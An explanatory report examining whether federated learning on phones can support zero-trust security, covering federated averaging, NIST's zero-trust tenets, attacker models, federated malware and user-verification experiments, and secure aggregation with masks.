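# Can federated learning strengthen mobile data security under a zero-trust model?

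## How federated learning works on phones, and what zero trust requires

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change. A central server averages the changes and sends out the improved model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 with phones in mind. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the photos people take and the text they type would make excellent training material, but that the text includes passwords and private messages, so keeping a central copy is a risk. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's QuickType keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier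 among the method's uses.

Zero trust is a security model from the defence of company and government networks. It trusts no user, device or network location by default and checks each request for access. Federated learning and zero trust seem well suited to protecting mobile devices together because both abandon the idea of a single safe central place. How similar they are depends on how each works.

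### One round of training

A model here is a long list of numbers, called parameters. All the phones help train a shared version, called the global model, which is improved in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran these rounds on Android phones.

A round begins when the server selects clients, which are phones or, strictly, the apps on them. A client volunteers only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands of clients may volunteer within a short window, and the server typically picks a few hundred. Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out during the round, so the server usually invites 130% of the number it needs. The clients whose contributions it combines are called the cohort.

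The server then sends each selected phone the current global model and a plan, which specifies the training program, the stored examples to use and the number of passes to make over them. The phone splits its examples into small batches. For each batch, it calculates the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. When it has finished, it subtracts the starting parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, called an update, to the server instead of the examples.

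If enough phones report in time, the server averages their updates, adds the average to the global model and starts another round. Otherwise it abandons the round. In Google's 2019 design, the server held each phone's update only in memory and wrote nothing to disk until it had combined the updates, so there was no log of individual updates for an intruder to steal.

Gboard's next-word predictor, for example, had about 1.4 million parameters and trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first guess was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the older model. Phones use a model for live predictions only after it has finished training. Engineers first test it and then release it in stages, which gives them a chance to catch a bad model before most users receive it.

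### The averaging formula

The rule for combining updates is federated averaging, and it weights each phone by how much data it trained on. Suppose k phones report. Write w for the current value of a parameter, Δ₁ to Δₖ for the phones' updates to it, and n₁ to nₖ for their numbers of examples. The new value is

w(new) = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₖΔₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Suppose three phones have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4. The server multiplies each update by that phone's number of examples, which gives 20, −30 and 240. It then divides the total, 230, by the 1,000 examples to get +0.23, so a parameter of 1.50 becomes 1.73. A plain average of the three updates would be about +0.17. The weighted average is higher because the phone with the most data also has the largest update. A real server does the same calculation for every parameter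 at once.

McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the phones' finished models rather than their updates. The two are equivalent because every phone in a round starts from the same w and the weights in the average add up to one. They also trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks did much worse than either when they started from different random points, but better than both when they started from the same point. Starting from a shared model lets each phone take many training steps before it reports, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step.

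For this arithmetic, the server needs only two totals, here 230 and 1,000, and doesn't need to see that a particular phone sent −0.1. Cryptographers have used this to hide the individual updates, which can leak the data behind them. But each phone reports its own update and count, and the formula doesn't check whether either is accurate, so a hostile client can poison the model.

### Millions of phones or a few institutions

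Federated learning on phones involves far more devices than federated learning among institutions such as hospitals and banks, though much of the research literature treats the two as alike. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) write in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that institutional systems usually have no more than a hundred clients. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical populations of one million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round.

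Federations of phones are larger than federations of hospitals, but the more important difference is that hospitals are known to their partners and take part repeatedly. A hospital has a name, a contract and a system administrator, and it joins every round, so its partners can remember how it behaved last time. A phone will probably join a given training task only once, and the server has no list from which to call up a particular device. Google designed its system this way so that people could take part anonymously. A defence that scores each participant on its record over many rounds may therefore work well among twenty hospitals but have no records to use on phones.

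### Attestation and trusted hardware

Google's designers had no account or history to check, so they checked the device using attestation, which is signed, hardware-rooted evidence of what software a device or server is running. Bonawitz and colleagues used Android's version to admit only genuine devices and apps. They claimed only "some protection" against poisoning by compromised phones, and they did not address content farms, where people steer the model by feeding it bad data through genuine phones.

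The same idea can also be applied from the phone to the server, using a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that keeps a computation secret from the machine's operator, prevents the operator from interfering with it, and can attest to the code inside. Attestation identifies a program but does not establish that it treats people's data well, so someone still has to publish the source code and show that the running program came from it. Timing and memory-access patterns can also reveal secrets. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, designers built TEEs to withstand attackers who control the surrounding software, such as the operating system, so they may not withstand someone who can take the hardware apart.

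TEEs have already changed what federated learning means. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) described the system that Google now uses to train models for Gboard. Phones upload encrypted data, a service inside a TEE manages the keys, and each upload carries a policy that limits which programs may later process it in TEEs on the server. Data therefore leaves the phone in the best-known deployment of federated learning, contrary to the popular summary. The system still provides a weaker but useful protection, because no readable copy of the data accumulates centrally.

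Shifting more of the training into server hardware makes it faster and easier to check, but the design then relies more on that hardware. In 2019, Avent and colleagues had already advised strongly against sending raw training examples to a server's TEE when updates would do, because if the hardware fails, an attacker who gets updates learns less than one who gets the examples.

### What zero trust requires

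The older approach to network security resembled a castle wall. Firewalls kept strangers out, and anyone who got inside could move about fairly freely. Gambo and Almulhem (2025), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, traced the reaction against it to the Jericho Forum, a group of security chiefs in the early 2000s, and to John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester, whose 2010 report established the name. The standard reference is now Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), *Zero Trust Architecture*. It describes zero trust as a set of ideas for making precise decisions about each access request, with the least privilege that the task needs, on a network that defenders must treat as already compromised. It sets out seven tenets, in substance these:

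1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, whatever network it crosses.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege that will do.
4. A changing policy decides each request, using the identity of the requester, the state of the device and, where useful, behaviour and surroundings.
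5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It checks identity and permission strictly before access and keeps checking during it.
7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, networks and requests, and uses it to improve security.

Two components carry this out. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. Its policy engine evaluates the evidence and makes the decision, which its policy administrator carries out. The policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. Device health is one of the main inputs to the decision. It includes whether the operating system is patched, whether the approved software is intact and whether the device has known vulnerabilities. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practice guide, adds the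 consistency of the user's behaviour as another input.

Rose and colleagues call everything beyond the gate an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport. Security staff screen each passenger once, and after that everyone in the boarding area is trusted equally. The gate cannot enforce rules beyond its own location, so a good design places it as close to the resource as possible to keep the zone small.

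US guidance for phones applies this scheme with tools that many organisations already have. *Applying Zero Trust Principles to Enterprise Mobility* (2022), a draft from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), notes that earlier federal documents treated a phone as just another endpoint. It pairs management software, which enforces settings on the phone, with threat-detection software, which can use the TEE or security chip to attest to the phone's condition in real time. It favours encrypted connections for single apps over an always-on link between the phone and a whole site, which would let an intruder move around the site's network. It also acknowledges that a phone cannot report its health while offline, and that some vendors claimed to offer continuous authentication without giving specifics for mobile devices.

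Android can give an organisation's rules engine more than 100 signals, including operating-system integrity and patch level, according to *Protect your business with Zero Trust security on Android* (Chappelle and Liderman, 2023). In its example, the identity company Okta blocked a phone without a PIN from opening a work app and showed the user how to fix the problem.

By 2026, some of the people who built zero trust thought it was too coarse. *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reported that Google's security engineers wanted a successor because AI agents now act inside company systems, and attackers can use the speed of AI to compromise privileged accounts. Their proposal, Beyond Zero, moves the access check from the application to the individual action and adds AI-driven judgement to the fixed rules. Google says early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse.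 InfoQ (2026) said smaller security teams would struggle with false positives, intent, auditing and cost. The AI-driven judgement matters for federated learning because a model that influences more decisions, and more specific ones, is a more useful target for an attacker who can corrupt it.

### Three claims that often run together

Advocates of combining federated learning with zero trust may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

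One use of federated learning here is to train models whose scores feed access decisions. A phone might run a model that detects malicious apps, or one that checks whether the person typing is the owner, and send its score to the policy engine. This fits easily into NIST's scheme, which already accepts behaviour as an input. But a centrally trained model with the same accuracy would serve the policy engine equally well. The case for federated training depends on whether it can learn from private data that no one could otherwise collect, and whether the resulting scores are accurate enough on real users to avoid repeatedly locking them out of their own accounts.

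Another argument is that federated learning reduces the amount of data a thief can take. McMahan and colleagues claimed from the start that, for suitable tasks, it limits the attack surface to the device, instead of the device and the cloud. This is a good argument, and it serves the zero-trust aim of preventing data breaches. But zero trust controls access to a store of data, while federated learning tries to avoid creating the store. The phones still hold everything they held before, and sometimes more, because an app may have to keep extra records of its user's behaviour for training. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore told app developers to encrypt those records and delete them after a set time. Avent and colleagues also stressed that federated learning in its basic form offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

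Zero trust also requires someone to verify the participants and operator of the federated learning system itself. A phone that sends an update is in effect requesting permission to write to a model that millions of other phones will run. A server that sends out a training plan is requesting permission to run a program on somebody's private data. Under zero trust, both requests would have to be checked. NIST's model mostly covers an organisation checking those who want its resources, but here the phone's owner also needs to check the organisation. McMahan and colleagues conceded from the outset that users must place "some trust" in the server. Eight years later, in *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) wrote that existing systems still offered little means of verifying what the server computes, and they set a goal of having phones and servers attest to each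 other.

Zero trust calls for collecting as much information as possible about every device and request. This conflicts with federated learning, in which the operator should learn as little as possible about any one phone. The cryptography that hides individual updates also makes them impossible to inspect. Attestation helps because it can verify a phone's software without identifying the owner, but it doesn't verify the contents of the update. Once a phone passes the check, its update is included in the average at full weight.

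Rose and colleagues wrote the tenets for work inside an organisation or with its partners. They explicitly excluded anonymous, consumer-facing services, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. NIST's model therefore covers a company training a threat detector on phones it manages, but not a keyboard app on a hundred million private phones, where zero trust's principles apply only by analogy.

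### The attackers

Whether a defence works depends on whom it has to stop. The table lists threat models adapted from Avent and colleagues to fit the basic design, in which phones send updates. It also adds the fake client, a participant with no real user behind it.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every message that reaches the server, including single updates unless cryptography or a TEE hides them | Nothing; the protocol runs as designed |
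| Malicious server | The same messages, plus whatever its own tampering exposes | The model and program that go out, the choice of clients, and the make-up of the cohort |
| Compromised client | The data on that phone, and the global model in each round it joins | The phone's training data, its update and the example count it reports |
| Fake client | The global model in each round it joins, but no real user's data | An invented update and count, possibly repeated across many fake clients |
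| Outsider holding the released model | The finished model's answers, or all its parameters if the attacker fully controls a phone that has it | Nothing in training |

In their 2024 paper, Daly and colleagues explained that the "honest-but-curious server" stands for someone who can store and study everything the server receives but cannot deploy new code on it. An employee who can access the server's memory but cannot release software is one example. Engineers who see several versions of a model during training have a level of access somewhere between that employee's and an outsider's, and how much to show them is a design choice.

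A real attacker can also fit more than one row. An operator who turns malicious can fill a cohort with fake clients and leave only one real person in it. The protocol still reveals only the total to the server, but the server already has the fake clients' numbers and can subtract them to find the real person's.

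## Laboratory tests of federated models that detect threats and verify users

Researchers have built federated models that detect malicious apps or intrusions, and others that check whether the person using a phone is its owner. A zero-trust policy engine could use the scores from both.

### From an app to a risk score

A malware detector starts from features, which are facts about an app that a program can turn into numbers. Static analysis reads features from the app's file without running the app. Every Android app has a manifest, which lists the permissions it requests and its main components. A detector can record each possible entry as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Dynamic analysis runs the app and records what it does, including its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The model turns these features into a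 score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the app is more likely to be malicious.

The policy engine then needs thresholds. It might let a phone with low scores open company email, block one with a high score and ask for another check when the scores fall in between. In *Don't Trust Us*, Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026) built a middle range like this into a detector that doesn't use federated learning. Their model classifies the apps it is confident about and sends the rest to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software.

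One weakness is that the score comes from the phone being assessed. Malware that controls the phone could report a low score, so the policy engine would also need attestation that the detector is genuine and intact.

Four measures recur in the tests. Recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless apps that the detector flags.

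### Tests on Android malware

Training a malware detector normally takes labelled examples, which phone owners can't supply because they mostly wouldn't have installed an app they knew was malicious. In *Less is More*, Gálvez, Moonsamy and Diaz (2020) designed an early federated detector, LiM, that doesn't need labels from phones. The server trains several ordinary classifiers on apps already known to be malicious or safe, then sends the classifiers to the phones. Each phone runs all of them on its own apps and calculates how much weight to give each one. The method looks for weights that should do at least as well as a chosen baseline classifier, even in the worst case. The phone sends back only these few weights, and the server averages them with weights from its own data.

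The test of LiM, a federated model that detects malicious apps, used 25,000 clean apps, 25,000 malicious ones and 200 clients simulated on one four-core desktop computer. Each client began with 96 preinstalled apps and added up to five per round for 50 rounds, with a 10% chance that any new app was malicious. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was about 95% on the server but only 73.7% on the clients, even in the best configuration. About half of the server's apps were malicious, while each client had so few malicious apps that one or two false alarms sharply reduced its precision.

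It is also unclear how much the federation helped. In the best configuration, LiM beat the server-trained baseline by 14 percentage points. But a different baseline, a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), reached 72.2% on the clients without federation, and LiM lowered that to 66.2%. This isn't very surprising, because LiM's phones only adjust the weights of classifiers that the server has already trained and never train those classifiers to recognize new malware.

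Nair, Kumar and Gupta (2025), in *AndroIDS*, made a cleaner comparison by training the same small neural network both centrally and federally. Their data were 5,832 labelled logs of system calls, 3,358 of them from malicious apps. They divided the logs among three, six or ten simulated clients, either evenly or so that one class dominated each client's share. These are the results with ten clients:

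| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.24% | 94.47% | 94.89% |
| Federated, even data | 96.46% | 89.43% | 87.67% |
| Federated, uneven data | 92.87% | 86.43% | 85.13% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the first two rows, but the share of malicious examples that the model missed rises from about 5% to 12%. With three clients, recall fell only from 94% on even data to 93% on uneven data. The loss from uneven data therefore grew as the same data was spread over more clients. The test stopped at ten clients because the dataset was too small to divide further.

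The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. If 58% of the test logs were malicious, as in the whole dataset, missing 12% of them would limit accuracy to about 93%. Nair and colleagues cut the logs into overlapping windows, which may have changed that proportion. The direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

A November 2026 experiment gives a starker example of misleading accuracy. Mashreghi, Badiei and Piran (2026), in *Consensus-Constrained Dual-Federated Optimization with Client-Side Dynamic Weighting*, compared six federated methods on three standard collections of Android apps, with 5, 10 and 15 clients simulated on one machine. With 15 clients, plain federated averaging reached 79.85% accuracy on one collection after ten rounds. But about 80% of the apps in that collection were malware, and the model labeled almost every app as malware, including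 practically all of the 180 clean apps in the test.

The likely cause is too little training. Each client had only about 190 apps to train on, and training ran for only ten rounds, whereas Gboard's next-word predictor needed 3,000. Two other methods reached about 97% on the same collection in the same ten rounds. Both use ADMM, an optimisation technique in which each client keeps a running record of how far its model has differed from the global one and uses that record to correct what it sends. Mashreghi and colleagues' new step lets a client that has scored poorly start its next round partly from its own earlier model. This raised ADMM's mean accuracy across all the tests only from 95.32% to 95.42%. *A Dynamic Weighted Federated Learning for Android Malware Classification* (2022) had already proposed a similar performance-based weighting for plain averaging. When Mashreghi and colleagues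 added their own version to plain averaging, it made almost no difference.

ADMM suits a small group of regular participants better than it does phones. In this test each client joined eight rounds out of ten on average, so its record stayed useful, while a phone will probably join a given task only once. The weighting also relies on accuracy figures that clients report and the server doesn't check, which is a poor fit with zero trust. The study had no centralised baseline, so we can't tell from it how much performance is lost through federation.

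### Whether malware detection needs federated learning

An app's file isn't usually private, because everyone who downloads the app gets the same file and a security company can collect it from the app store. The sensitive facts are who has installed the app and what it does on that person's phone. Massidda and colleagues therefore argue that federated learning is often the wrong tool here. It needs servers to coordinate the phones, has to cope with phones that differ in power and availability, and makes them do the training. Their centrally trained detector reads only the app file. It reached an F1 of 0.87 on apps from 2024 and 2025, with the test split by date. It passed only 6.7% of the test apps to a sandbox, which contains no real user's data.

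LiM hides from the provider which apps a person has installed, and it covers apps from outside the official store. But a phone can get both benefits by downloading a centrally trained detector and running it locally. Gálvez and colleagues objected that local detectors become inaccurate as malware changes. Downloading a new model regularly would solve much of this problem, as long as the company can find the new malware by other means.

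The case for federated learning is stronger when the detector needs to learn from behaviour on real phones. Some malware detects a test environment and runs harmlessly there, and Massidda and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysis on real devices beat analysis in emulators for this reason. They add that newer sandboxes imitate real phones well enough to narrow the gap. But if the behaviour that reveals the malware appears only on a user's own phone, the training data is a record of that person's activity, which is a good reason not to gather it in one place.

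### How uneven data can hide attacks

Clients in a real federation have different data. One phone may run dozens of games and another only a bank's app, and most will never have had malware. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

*Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* (Villegas-Ch, 2026) reports the largest loss from uneven data in these studies. Its dataset combined three sources into 71,980 records of behaviour from industrial sensors, other connected equipment and medical devices, not phones, and 22,698 of the records were used for evaluation. Centralised training gave a recall of 0.993 and an F1 of 0.981. Federated averaging cut recall to 0.530, so the model missed 47 attacks in every 100 instead of fewer than one. On the medical devices, recall was only 0.290. The federated model's AUC was still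 0.995 despite its low recall.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal event. It measures only ranking, while recall is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. For example, a model might give two attacks scores of 0.45 and 0.40 and two normal events scores of 0.10 and 0.05. Both attacks outrank both normal events, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But if the threshold is 0.5, the model catches neither attack and its recall is 0.

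Uneven data can produce this pattern. A client whose data contains very few attacks can reduce its training error by giving everything a low score. If many clients do this, averaging their updates lowers the scores of attacks everywhere. Clients with different equipment may also push the same parameter in opposite directions, so their updates partly cancel and the model responds only weakly to attacks that appear in few clients' data. Villegas-Ch also found that the federated model's probabilities were further from the actual frequency of attacks, which fits this explanation.

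With an AUC that high, a lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost recall. Choosing it well, however, requires labelled attacks from each kind of device. The operator of a centralised system usually has these, but the operator of a federation may not, because it built the system to avoid collecting such data.

The loss may not be the same size on phones. In the Android experiment by Nair and colleagues, making the data uneven lowered recall by less than three points. But that test had ten clients and a fairly even mix of malicious and harmless logs overall, and data on real phones would be much more lopsided.

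### False alarms when malware is rare

Most of these datasets contain a far higher proportion of malware than ordinary phones do, which makes the detectors' alarms look more reliable than they would be in everyday use. Suppose that people install 100,000 apps and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the malicious apps. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its 1,094 alarms is correct.

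Recall is 95% throughout the table, and only the false-alarm rate changes. The two higher rates, 1.83% and 10.86%, come from the best method in the tests by Mashreghi and colleagues. The first is its rate on Drebin, a widely used collection of Android apps, and the second is its average over all three collections. Most of the false alarms in that average came from models that had not trained for long enough.

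| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1.83% | 1,828 | 4.9% |
| 10.86% | 10,849 | 0.9% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about half the alarms are correct. A policy engine that locked people out of their work on every alarm would soon become intolerable, but it could use the same score to choose apps for closer inspection. Sandboxing 1,094 of 100,000 apps is a reasonable amount of work, and it still catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones if the sandbox recognises them.

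### Checking that the user is the owner

A password or fingerprint shows who unlocked the phone, but not who is holding it ten minutes later. Continuous authentication keeps checking the user's identity in the background. The phone records short stretches of signals such as typing rhythm, swipes, movement or voice, and a model scores how well each stretch matches the owner's earlier behaviour. If the score falls too low, the policy engine can prompt for a PIN or close a sensitive app. This suits zero trust, which requires checks to continue during access.

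Verifying users from phone signals has been fairly accurate, but not accurate enough to lock a phone automatically. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) cites an experiment by Murmuria and colleagues that combined touch, gestures, movement and power consumption on Android phones. With 59 users, the equal error rate, where the system rejects the owner as often as it accepts an impostor, was 6.1% to 6.9%. At that rate, a phone that checked its owner 100 times a day would wrongly reject them six or seven times. A more lenient threshold would reduce false rejections but let more impostors through.

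The case for federated learning is stronger in user verification than in malware detection. To tell people apart, a model has to learn from many people's voices, faces and habits. In other work that the same paper cites, the Wi-Fi networks a phone joined could identify its user up to 93% of the time, and such patterns stayed stable over 19 months. Collecting these patterns centrally would create a tracking database. The data are also easier to label, because the phone can assume that whoever uses it during setup is the owner.

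Federated training of a verification model is difficult because each phone has examples of only one person. The model turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two recordings of one person and different for recordings of two people. Training normally pulls one person's embeddings together and pushes different people's apart, but a phone with one person's data can only do the first. If every phone does only that, the model can meet the training objective by giving everyone the same embedding, and then it can't tell anyone apart. An earlier method had the server push different users' embeddings apart, but the server then had to see the embedding used to verify each user.

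*Federated Learning of User Verification Models Without Sharing Embeddings* (Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, FedUV, that avoids this problem. The server gives each phone a unique ID number. The phone adds secret random digits of its own and puts the result through an error-correcting code. This produces a longer string of +1s and −1s that is certain to differ from every other phone's string in many places. Each phone then trains the shared model to output something close to its own string when, for example, its owner speaks. Because the strings are far apart from the start, the phones don't need to push them apart during training.

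To check a new recording, the phone multiplies each number in the model's output by the matching number in its secret string and averages the products to get a score. For example, if the string is (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the output is (+1, −1, +1, −1), the products are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the score is 0.5. The phone accepts the recording if the score reaches a threshold. It sets the threshold using more of the owner's samples, so that, say, 90% of them pass.

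Longer strings make impostors easier to reject. Any two strings of 127 numbers differ in at least 21 places, so an output that perfectly matches one user's string could still score up to 0.67 against another's. With 511 numbers, the strings differ in at least 175 places, and the highest such score is 0.32. Longer strings did improve the results, but they required more computation and communication.

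Hosseini and colleagues tested FedUV, which keeps users' embeddings secret, with 1,000 users for each of three kinds of data: two-second voice clips from YouTube videos, photos of celebrities and images of handwritten digits. It accepted the right user more than 80% of the time while accepting fewer than 10% of impostors. It performed as well as the earlier method, in which the server sees the embeddings. Ordinary federated training, which reveals embeddings to the server and to other users, did better in most cases, especially at thresholds that accepted the right user more than 90% of the time.

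FedUV shows that phones can train a verifier together without revealing the secret that each one checks against. The experiment had no centrally trained baseline, and it ran for 20,000 rounds with 1% of the users in each, so an average user took part about 200 times. It used clear photos and voice clips, which are a different sort of evidence from hours of typing and walking, and it didn't test whether FedUV would work for continuous authentication.

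### Prototypes that combine federated learning with zero trust

Several recent prototypes carry both names. Their tests used small computers, synthetic vehicle data, drone signals and simulated networks, but no phones.

*Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* (Alshehri and Tunc, 2026) describes the test with the most real hardware. The researchers connected five Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers, to environmental sensors and added virtual devices to make 25 clients. All devices had to authenticate and encrypt their traffic. The clients trained an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and rebuild normal network traffic. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error counts as a sign of attack. This approach needs no labelled attacks, but malicious traffic already present during training will pass as normal.

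The prototype scored an F1 of 0.9091 and an AUC of 1.0, but the attacks were synthetic. Alshehri and Tunc made them by altering the features of normal traffic, for instance by switching off encryption or sending packets much faster, and the model separated them from normal traffic perfectly. The F1 then follows from the test's design, because they set the threshold so that 5% of normal traffic would trigger an alarm and compared each type of attack with four times as much normal traffic. For every 100 attacks, the model caught all 100 and raised 20 false alarms on 400 normal samples, which gives a precision of 100/120, or 0.833, and an F1 of 0.909. The same detector would have a much lower F1 if attacks were rarer.

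That 5% matters because the system can block all traffic from a device in response to its own alarms. It passes each alarm to a language model, which writes a report and chooses a response. Alshehri and Tunc fine-tuned the language model on 500 examples of attacks, and the response in every example was to reject the connection or block the source. The model was therefore not trained to recognise a false alarm and leave the device alone.

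Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, comes closer to applying zero trust in both directions. The devices are vehicle add-ons, such as diagnostic dongles. When a device requests a software update, a policy engine combines the model's risk score with evidence such as the age of the device's last attestation, then allows, challenges or quarantines the device. The server also checks each device's contribution to training and can reject any that is unusually large, makes the model worse on test data or conflicts with the attestation.

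In Puppala's test, F1 for detecting intrusions rose from 0.856 with plain federated averaging to 0.897, and an access decision took 44 milliseconds on average. However, all 144,000 records were synthetic and came from 240 simulated devices. Puppala generated the labels as well as the features, so the scores measure how well the models recover patterns built into the generator. Puppala states that the results are not a claim of production readiness.

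Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication*, tried to recognise drones from their radio signals. To apply zero trust, the server accepts models only from authorised clients. With five clients, the system correctly identified known drone types more than 80% of the time. Its AUC for detecting unknown types was 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is weak for a security system, which needs to detect unfamiliar devices.

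*Dynamic Authentication and Granularized Authorization with a Cross-Domain Zero Trust Architecture* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2025) uses a federated model to help one network judge a device that arrives from another. Each network trains on the behaviour of its own devices and shares only model parameters. The receiving network predicts how the visiting device will behave, decides whether to admit it and issues a one-time token. The token lets the device reach the resource without authenticating again, which fits poorly with zero trust's continuous checking. Simulations showed lower delay and higher throughput than rival schemes, but these results do not measure how many intruders the system would stop.

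Model parameters can leak the data behind them, so Ma and colleagues are wrong to write that "there is no risk of leaking information about the devices" because the networks never share their raw data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Zero-Trust Foundation Models*, a survey that proposes a similar combination for connected devices, and note that existing federated protocols remain open to attackers inside and outside the system. *Zero trust security architecture enhanced with federated learning for modern network environments* (2025) proposes a design for company networks and supports it with a mathematical formulation and performance comparisons.

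### How the simulations differ from phones in use

Simulated clients often have little in common with phones. Mashreghi and colleagues divided the Drebin collection among five clients, giving each about 2,400 apps, of which nearly 900 were malicious. An antivirus company's archive might look like that, but no ordinary phone does, so the experiment is better evidence about a few such companies pooling their knowledge than about phones. LiM's clients, which each had 96 preinstalled apps and added a few new ones per round, were much more realistic, and LiM's scores on them were much lower.

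The other Android tests also gave every client correct labels. In practice, a security company could supply labels by sending phones a list of known malware, but the phones would then learn only about apps that the company had already identified and could train on itself. A phone adds new information when it meets an app that nobody has classified, but it has no label for that app.

Attackers in most of these tests did not adapt to the detector, because the malware in a fixed dataset was written without knowledge of it. Random splits also let a model train on apps closely related to those in its test. Splitting by date, as Massidda and colleagues did, is a harder and fairer test because the model has to classify apps newer than any it trained on. Gálvez and colleagues chose their training apps at random, and Mashreghi and colleagues left date-based tests for future work.

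Real malware authors would also have the detector, since they need only one phone in the federation to get a copy. They could test new malware on it in private, change whatever raises the score and release only the versions that pass. LiM's test did allow for an attacker who could alter an app's features, but that attacker also controlled half the clients, so the test belongs with the poisoning experiments. The FedUV test used other people's ordinary voices, faces and handwriting as impostor samples, and none of those people was trying to imitate the owner, as a thief with a cloned voice would.

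## What the proofs guarantee: secure aggregation and differential privacy

Keeping data on the phone does not alone guarantee privacy, because the phone calculates every update from that data. A next-word predictor, for example, typically stores a group of parameters for each word it knows. Training on a sentence can change the groups for the words in that sentence and leave most others unchanged, so the update shows which words the person typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) warned that a user's latest update can sometimes reveal individual words. Google's early system combined updates immediately and kept no log of them, but this protection relied on a policy that could change or fail.

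Secure aggregation and differential privacy each provide a formal guarantee, which is a limit on what an attacker can work out from the information they are assumed to see. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the phones' updates but no single update. In the 2017 version, every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out in the sum.

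Suppose three phones have updates of 5, 7 and 3. Phones 1 and 2 share the mask r₁₂ = 4, phones 1 and 3 share r₁₃ = 9, and phones 2 and 3 share r₂₃ = 2. The lower-numbered phone in each pair adds the mask.

| Phone | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 4 + 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 4 + 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 9 − 2 | −8 |
| Total | 15 | | 15 |

The server can compute the sum of the updates, 15, but it can't recover the individual updates, because updates of 10, 1 and 4 with masks of 4, 4 and 8 would have produced the same three messages.

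Masks as small as these would still leak some information, since a very large message would suggest a large update. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, and it picks each mask at random from the whole range, with every value equally likely. If the numbers wrap at 100, phone 3 sends 92 instead of −8, and the total of 115 wraps round to 15. With masks like these, the messages look completely random apart from their sum. A phone masks every parameter this way and can also mask its example count, which gives the server the two totals it needs for a weighted average.

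Phones can't usually contact each other directly, so they agree on masks through the server. Each phone publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key. Phone 1 combines its private key with phone 2's public key, phone 2 does the reverse, and both get the same secret number. Each phone then uses a pseudorandom generator to expand that number into a mask for every parameter. The proof assumes that nobody can calculate the secret number from the two public keys. Someone who stored the messages and later found a way to calculate it could remove the masks.

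### When phones drop out

If phone 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server receives 18 and 5, which add up to 23. The two remaining updates add up to 12. The extra 11 comes from phone 3's masks, 9 and 2, which no longer cancel.

The protocol prepares for this with secret sharing. Each phone splits its private key into pieces and gives one to each of the other phones. Any t pieces can rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When phone 3 disappears, the server collects t pieces of its key from the surviving phones, rebuilds the key, recalculates the masks and subtracts 11.

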